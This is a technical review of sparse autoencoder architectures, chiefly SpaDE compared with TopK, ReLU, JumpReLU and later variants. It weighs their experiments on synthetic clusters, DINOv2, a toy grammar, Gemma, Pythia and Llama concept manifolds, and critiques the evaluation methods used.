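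TopK's result is harder to attribute to geometry. A 60-degree wedge centered on an inner cluster contains about 99.9% of that cluster's points and almost no others, so TopK's receptive fields could in principle fit all six clusters. The experiment used values of $k$ from 4 to 64, although the data have only two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that TopK's scores may reflect variation among its latents, and their explanation of its reconstruction error points to another possible reason.

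### Why reconstruction error missed the difference

All four designs reached similar reconstruction errors, so the gap in F1 would not have been visible from error alone. At high L0, TopK had clearly the lowest error. According to the paper, its solution was redundant, with two latents serving as perpendicular axes for the whole dataset.

Two latents, one for each axis, can reconstruct any point in a plane with zero error, but each latent is then active on nearly every point and scores about 0.29 on every cluster. If latent values can't be negative, a learned bias must first move the origin far enough for all the data to lie in one quadrant. TopK's wedges fit the clusters when their common corner is in the middle of them, and moving the origin would also move that corner away.

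By contrast, an ideal code for reading concepts has one latent per cluster and rebuilds every point as its cluster's center. It scores 1 on every cluster, but it has some error because it ignores the scatter within clusters. That scatter is about 0.044 out of a total variance of 5.04, so the normalized MSE is about 0.9%. The unreadable code reconstructs the points better, but it uses two latents per point instead of one. This difference is a reason to report L0 alongside error, though neither number depends on whether latents match concepts. In their shorter account, Hindupur and colleagues therefore argue that plots of error against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, are insufficient.

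The experiments also measured the cosine similarity between the whole codes of different points. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, three of the clusters had such similar codes that a clustering algorithm merged them. TopK mixed clusters in pairs. SpaDE separated the clusters almost perfectly, but the algorithm split one of them in two. High similarity here means that clusters share latents, and their codes can still differ enough to tell them apart.

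Hindupur and colleagues describe the divided cluster as a sign that SpaDE can overspecialize. If several prototypes cover one cluster, points on opposite sides of it may share no active latents, which gives their codes a similarity of zero. The number of dead latents, which never activate, fits this explanation. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK had many dead latents when codes were very sparse, while SpaDE had significantly fewer at every sparsity level. With 128 latents and only six clusters, an SAE that keeps more latents in use is likely to divide clusters among them.

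### Clusters of different dimension

The second dataset has five Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions, and each cluster's directions include all those of the one before it. All five have the same total variance, so each direction carries 21 times as much variance in the 6-direction cluster as in the 126-direction one. The SAEs had 512 latents.

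Hindupur and colleagues measured L0 and normalized MSE separately for each cluster. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and its error rose with the cluster's dimension. Normalized MSE fell below 20% for a cluster only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension, which for the six-dimensional cluster took $k = 8$.

This threshold is approximate, because the experiment tried only powers of two. For the largest cluster, 64 active latents failed and 128 succeeded. If $k$ active latents capture $k$ of a round cluster's $D$ directions, they leave a fraction $1 - k/D$ of its variance unexplained. By that estimate, 101 latents would be enough to bring the error below 20% for a 126-dimensional cluster. The results therefore fit a threshold at 80% of the cluster's dimension as well as they fit one at the full dimension.

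ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE all used more latents for clusters of higher dimension, to different extents, and stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE's L0 almost equaled the true dimension of every cluster. This is plausible because SpaDE rebuilds a point as a weighted average of atoms, and a region with $D$ dimensions needs at least $D + 1$ of them, or 7 for the smallest cluster and 127 for the largest. But the match depended on the setting, and a researcher couldn't use it to choose a setting for activations from a real network, where the true dimensions are unknown.

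The paper also assigns each latent to the cluster on which it is most active, then checks whether latents from different clusters co-occur, meaning that they are active on the same points. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, latents from different clusters co-occurred when codes were dense but not when codes were sparse. In SpaDE, they did not co-occur in either case.

Hindupur and colleagues treat co-occurrence across clusters as a fault, which makes sense if each latent is supposed to represent one cluster. But in the nested design, all five clusters vary along the same first six directions, so an efficient dictionary could use the same latents for those directions in every cluster. Those latents would describe real structure in the data, yet they would count as mixing concepts.

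### How much did the choice of data decide?

Hindupur and colleagues built both datasets to violate assumptions they had already derived, so some results were nearly inevitable. For example, a fixed $k$ was almost certain to fail the second test because no single $k$ can match both 6 and 126 dimensions. The derivations did not guarantee that ReLU and JumpReLU would adapt as predicted or that training SpaDE would produce codes of suitable size, so those results are more informative.

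The first dataset also suits SpaDE especially well. Its clusters are all round, and the two closest centers are 1.73 apart, or nearly 12 standard deviations. K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of a few centers, could recover them. Neither dataset violates SpaDE's assumption that Euclidean distance separates concepts. Long, thin clusters lying side by side would have been a harder test.

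In response to such concerns, the paper presents SpaDE as an illustration of how to design an SAE around known properties of the data, "not a proposal for the best SAE". This answers the complaint that the tests favor SpaDE, since the framework predicts that an SAE will do well on data that fit its assumptions. It doesn't settle whether heterogeneity calls for a new encoder, because a smaller change to TopK was already available.

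### Letting the number of latents vary

Three months before the SpaDE paper appeared, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the fixed $k$ for individual inputs. For a batch of $n$ activations, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest latent values in the batch, so only the average number of active latents per input is fixed. On a language model's activations, the number for a single input ranged from one to more than 80. Hindupur and colleagues cite BatchTopK but did not test it.

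BatchTopK would probably not have solved both problems. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the competition within a batch with a single threshold for all latents. This turns the encoder into a JumpReLU, so it should have the same difficulty with the inner clusters.

It might also adapt poorly to the second dataset. A shared threshold keeps only the larger values, and because the clusters have equal total variance, values are smaller in clusters with more dimensions. If each cluster had a total variance of 1, each side of each direction had its own latent, and the threshold were 0.1, an average of about 5 latents would be active for the six-dimensional cluster, but only about 33 for the 126-dimensional one. This arrangement is idealized, and training could find a better one, so an experiment is needed.

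In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that the number of active latents in BatchTopK varies largely by accident, since several high values may reflect redundancy or noise. SoftSAE instead trains a small extra network to predict how many latents each input needs, and keeps that many of the largest values. During most of training it uses a smooth version of this selection, because gradients can't pass through a hard cut-off. A penalty discourages the average number of active latents from exceeding a chosen limit. Wang and colleagues achieve something similar with sparsemax, which in one of their examples assigned two concepts to simple images and six to complex ones.

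SoftSAE's predictions look sensible. The images with the highest predicted counts mostly contain text or several objects, and those with the lowest mostly show one object on a plain background. But these examples concern the complexity of an input, which differs from the intrinsic dimension of a concept. Stępień and colleagues did not test SoftSAE on data with known dimensions.

On real activations, varying the number of active latents helped much less than one might expect from the synthetic results. Stępień and colleagues compared four designs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model, with a target of 80 active latents. The absorption rate in the table measures how often a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken its place, so lower is better. Matryoshka SAEs organize their latents into a hierarchy.

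| SAE | Average L0 | Variance explained | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80.0 | 88.2% | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 88.2% | 0.116 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 87.4% | 0.093 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 86.9% | 0.015 |

TopK explained as much variance as any other design, though it used about five more latents per input. SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK at this target, but more at a target of 20 (0.299 against 0.255). SoftSAE also took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the others. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest absorption. It also lets the number of latents per input vary, through a global threshold, but so does BatchTopK, which had an absorption rate almost eight times as high. Matryoshka's advantage therefore more likely comes from its hierarchy than from the variable number of latents.

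## Do the findings hold for trained vision and language models?

Hindupur and colleagues also compared the four SAE designs on activations from a trained vision model and a small trained language model. SpaDE's latents matched the researchers' labels best in both. SpaDE did less well in later tests on larger language models.

### Image classes in DINOv2

The vision model was DINOv2-base, which learned from images without labels. The researchers ran it on Imagenette, which has about 1,500 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. These classes served as the concepts. DINOv2 turns each image into 261 tokens. Of these, 256 represent square patches of the image, one summarizes the whole image, and four are "registers" that serve as extra working space. Each SAE had 200 latents and trained on about 200 million examples, which came from fifty passes over these tokens.

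SpaDE had the highest F1 on every class. Its best latents reached an F1 of 1 on tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. In the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, latents from different classes were often active on the same inputs. In SpaDE, this happened only with certain pairs of latents.

For five of the ten classes, the paper also includes attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a latent. Some SpaDE latents responded to the fins of fish, the windows and stairs of churches, or the eyes, ears and snouts of dogs. Others separated foreground from background.

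These maps are hard to reconcile with a perfect class score if F1 counts tokens. A latent for snouts is active on only a few patches of each dog picture. If those patches make up 5% of the tokens in the class, the latent's recall is 0.05 and its F1 is at most about 0.1. A latent with an F1 of 1 would have to be active on every patch, including the grass behind the dog. If F1 counts whole images, a snout latent could score 1, because English springers are the only dogs in Imagenette. The paper doesn't specify which. Either way, a score of 1 on this class doesn't show whether a latent represents English springers or dogs in general.

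The small size of the SAEs also limits what the experiment can show. An SAE usually has more latents than the activations have dimensions, but these SAEs had only 200 latents for DINOv2-base's 768 dimensions. With 20 latents for each class, the task is closer to clustering. A comparison with k-means using 200 centers would have shown how much SpaDE adds to ordinary clustering, but the paper doesn't include one.

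Hindupur and colleagues interpret the uneven scores of ReLU and JumpReLU as a sign that some classes are less linearly separable than others. But a suitable flat boundary may exist that training didn't find. A linear classifier trained on the class labels could distinguish these explanations. A three-dimensional plot shows SpaDE's prototypes spread among the classes, but its three axes capture only 24% of the variance. Classes that overlap in the plot may be well separated in the other 765 dimensions.

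The paper also gives two learning rates for JumpReLU, $10^{-3}$ in the main text and $10^{-4}$ in the appendix. The discrepancy makes the JumpReLU result harder to reproduce, but it doesn't affect the comparison of SpaDE with ReLU and TopK.

### Parts of speech in a toy grammar

For the language experiment, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on strings from a probabilistic grammar. The grammar starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols according to rules, each with a fixed probability, until only words remain. The strings imitated English sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and the concepts were parts of speech. The transformer's activations had 128 dimensions, and each SAE had 256 latents.

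SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. SpaDE was the only design without latents that co-occurred across parts of speech. The parts of speech had different effective dimensions, so TopK needed a different $k$ for each to bring its normalized MSE below 5%.

SpaDE's lead over the other designs is unlikely to come from more careful tuning. The researchers reused SpaDE's penalty strength from the synthetic clusters, while for the other designs they tried a range of settings and reported the ones with the best F1 scores. They also found that the other designs' settings did not transfer between tasks.

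SpaDE's codes reflected a word's position in the sentence more than the other autoencoders' codes did. This could be useful information or a mild form of the overspecialization that split one of the synthetic clusters. A latent with an F1 of 1 covers a whole part of speech, so the positional information must come from other latents or from differences in the latents' values.

Each input in both experiments has exactly one label, either a photograph's class or the part of speech of a word in the toy grammar. Such labels suit SpaDE because its penalty has a "soft clustering bias", as Hindupur and colleagues note in the paper's appendix. In their shorter account, they attribute SpaDE's success on both networks mainly to its ability to "tile" the regions that concepts occupy by covering them with many local latents. The results are good evidence that SpaDE finds mutually exclusive categories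 in real activations, but the experiments don't test the case that seemed hardest for it in theory, where concepts combine freely and SpaDE may assign one latent to each combination.

### Several concepts in one sentence

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, one of SpaDE's designers, is a co-author. The team generated 382,459 training sentences and labeled each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained SAEs on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. In some runs they made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often, to see whether the SAEs would confuse them.

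For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they find the latent whose activity correlates with it most strongly. Their main score is the average of these correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Linear classifiers trained on the labels did much better than any SAE until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, TopK and sparse shift autoencoders did best. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences instead of from single activations. SpaDE scored lower than the best of these, but its score held steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5, while the score of sparse shift autoencoders held steady up to 1.

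SpaDE's lead on exclusive labels did not carry over to this test. The test may favor TopK, since every sentence has exactly four concept values, which makes a fixed number of active latents less of a limitation. TopK did worse on positive sentiment than on the other concepts.

Mueller and colleagues found that in every SAE design they tested, most latents were informative about only one concept. This is evidence that SpaDE did not learn a pure combination code, in which each latent stands for one of the 48 possible combinations of the four concepts' values. In such a code, each latent would help to predict all four concepts, and none could correlate with "science" at more than about 0.25.

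SpaDE's reconstruction error is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. When science and positive sentiment always occurred together in training, the test sentences included combinations the SAE had not seen. On Gemma, SpaDE's normalized MSE was 0.167 in this case, compared with 0.094 when the concepts were uncorrelated. TopK's rose less, from 0.218 to 0.269, and ReLU's fell slightly. We would expect SpaDE's error to rise if some of its prototypes corresponded to particular combinations, although the correlated training sets also differed in other ways.

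In all designs, information about one concept was usually spread over several latents. On Gemma, a classifier restricted to a small number of latents improved little beyond about ten SpaDE latents, but was still improving at 50 ReLU latents. SpaDE therefore concentrated the information in fewer latents than ReLU did.

The SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity, which complicates the comparison. These figures are for uncorrelated concepts:

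| SAE | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: latents inactive | Pythia: variance explained | Pythia: latents inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 58.7% |
| TopK | 78.1% | 99.4% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| SpaDE | 90.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 58.8% |
| Public SAE trained on natural text | 93.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

On Gemma, SpaDE explained more variance than TopK but used about five times as large a share of its latents. On Pythia, about 41% of SpaDE's latents were active at once, almost the same as for ReLU, so its code was hardly sparse. Mueller and colleagues used the same SpaDE settings on both models, apart from the batch size, so the settings didn't transfer as easily here as they did in the toy grammar. The public SAE for Gemma explained more variance than SpaDE with a smaller share of its latents, but it had far more training data, and shares of latents aren't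 strictly comparable between SAEs of different widths.

SpaDE also needed more memory, so on Gemma the researchers cut its batch size from 128 sequences to 64 and kept the number of training steps the same. Doubling the steps to make up for the smaller batches reduced the loss very little.

Finally, they tested steering. They set the latent that best matched a concept to five times its maximum value and measured the effect on every concept. Their main table covers ReLU, TopK and sparse shift autoencoders but not SpaDE. Steering often changed unrelated concepts too. For ReLU on Pythia, the effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.29 times the combined effect on the others. The latents had looked well separated when the researchers measured only correlations, so a high F1 score doesn't guarantee that a latent gives precise control.

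SpaDE would need a different steering procedure because its values sum to one and its atoms act as positions rather than directions. Raising one value alone would push the reconstruction away from the origin along that atom. To move the reconstruction toward the atom, a researcher would also have to lower the other values.

In a more recent test, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The paper tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activation shifts between one move and the next. With raw activations, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time. The paper then did the same with the codes of eight kinds of SAE, including SpaDE and a variant that uses cosine similarity. A Gated SAE, which separates the decision to activate a latent from the choice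 of its value, did best at about 75%. This task may put SpaDE at a disadvantage, because its codes each sum to one and so can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, however far apart the activations are. The task also depends on the whole code, so it gives little evidence about whether single latents match concepts.

### Spanning a curve or tiling it

The tests so far treat concepts as categories, but many concepts vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026), co-written by SpaDE designers Lubana and Thomas Fel, examined such concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations. The researchers gave the model prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures filled in. The activations formed roughly a circle for days of the week, a helix for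 years and a bowl-shaped surface for colors. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways, which the paper calls capture and tiling. In capture, the same few latents describe the whole shape. A circle, for example, lies in a plane that two atoms can span, and with an offset that keeps their latents' values positive, those two latents can describe every point on the circle. In tiling, many latents each cover a short arc. If the arcs barely overlap, so that one latent switches off as the next switches on, the curve is "shattered". If several redundant latents cover each region and their groups overlap, the result is "dilution".

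Bhalla and colleagues first reproduced all three outcomes by training TopK SAEs on artificial data in which each point mixed four of 48 known shapes. Capture was best when $k$ was around 4. Smaller values led to shattering and larger ones to dilution. They then trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama activations from 500 million tokens. The number of latents needed to reconstruct each shape was much larger than the dimension of the space containing it, and the latents overlapped, as in dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others tracked the decade.

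Latents like these are misleading when read one at a time. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work by the research company Goodfire, describes one temperature latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another that covers extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

The researchers therefore looked for groups of latents to read together. They recorded each latent as $s_i = 1$ when active and $-1$ when inactive, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

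$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive latents, and the constant makes these probabilities sum to one. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, after accounting for all the others. Latents that jointly span a shape have positive couplings, and latents that cover separate parts of it have negative ones. Grouping latents by the strength of their couplings recovered the shapes for temperature, color and political bias. It also revealed a shape the researchers had not looked for, related to measurement error in scientific text. Similarity between the latents' atoms did not predict these groups well, because atoms on different parts of a curve can point in quite different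 directions.

SpaDE's tiling counted as a success in the DINOv2 and grammar experiments because the labels were categories. On a circle of weekdays, though, a latent that covers only Monday has an F1 of 1 for "Monday" but 0.25 for "day of the week", since its recall is one in seven. Whether it has found the concept depends on which concept the researcher was looking for. SpaDE's tiling may still be easier to work with than dilution. Bhalla and colleagues consider shattering closer to the way point-based SAEs like SpaDE work, and they expect cleanly shattered latents to form clearer groups than diluted ones, but they didn't test this grouping method on SpaDE.

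### Concepts as points

The same paper distinguishes SAEs that treat concepts as directions from SAEs that treat them as points. In the first kind, atoms have length one and latents can take any non-negative value, so each active latent adds its own contribution. The second kind includes SpaDE, whose atoms are points combined in a weighted average.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that points can't separate concepts that occur together. Suppose each activation is $m_1 + m_2$, where $m_1$ lies on one shape $\mathcal{M}_1$, $m_2$ lies on another shape $\mathcal{M}_2$, and the two shapes occupy orthogonal subspaces. If landmarks cover the set of all such sums to within a distance $\varepsilon$, they prove that every landmark $P_j$ satisfies

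$$d(P_j, \mathcal{M}_1) \ge \min_{m_2 \in \mathcal{M}_2} \|m_2\| - \varepsilon$$

For example, let $\mathcal{M}_1$ be the circle of weekdays and $\mathcal{M}_2$ a temperature curve whose points are all at least 2 from the origin. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, every landmark is at least 1.9 from the weekday circle.

Each landmark fixes both a day and a temperature, so covering every pair of seven days and ten temperatures takes 70 landmarks, while separate latents for each value would take 17. The distance itself isn't really the problem. If the temperature never changed, the landmarks could form a perfect copy of the weekday circle, shifted by a constant, and the bound would still hold.

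The proof also assumes that the landmarks cover the joint set, but doesn't show that a point-based SAE has to arrange them that way. In the earlier example of ten on-off concepts, eleven atoms were enough, although SpaDE's penalty favored one latent per combination. The lemma therefore describes what goes wrong if SpaDE tiles combinations, and the penalty gives a reason to expect that it will. As one remedy, Bhalla and colleagues suggest dividing the latents into blocks, with the values in each block summing to one, so that one block could describe the day and another the temperature.

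The researchers trained SpaDE on Llama, but it explained only about 62% of the variance, below their 85% cut-off for the main analysis, so they used it only to compare architectures. Its atoms differed substantially from those of direction-based SAEs. But the SAEs agreed closely when the researchers compared only latent values along a single shape, which suggests that different dictionaries can preserve much the same geometry.

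The 62% figure is the clearest sign so far that SpaDE may perform poorly on a large language model, but it is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report SpaDE's width, sparsity level or penalty strength. The requirement that values sum to one probably doesn't explain the result alone. Wang and colleagues, whose SAE uses sparsemax without distances, reported a normalized error of 0.005 on activations from GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.014 for a TopK SAE of the same width. GPT-2 Small is a much smaller model and the two SAEs weren't matched for sparsity, so SpaDE's weaker result could come from its distances, its penalty, its tuning or the difficulty of the larger model.
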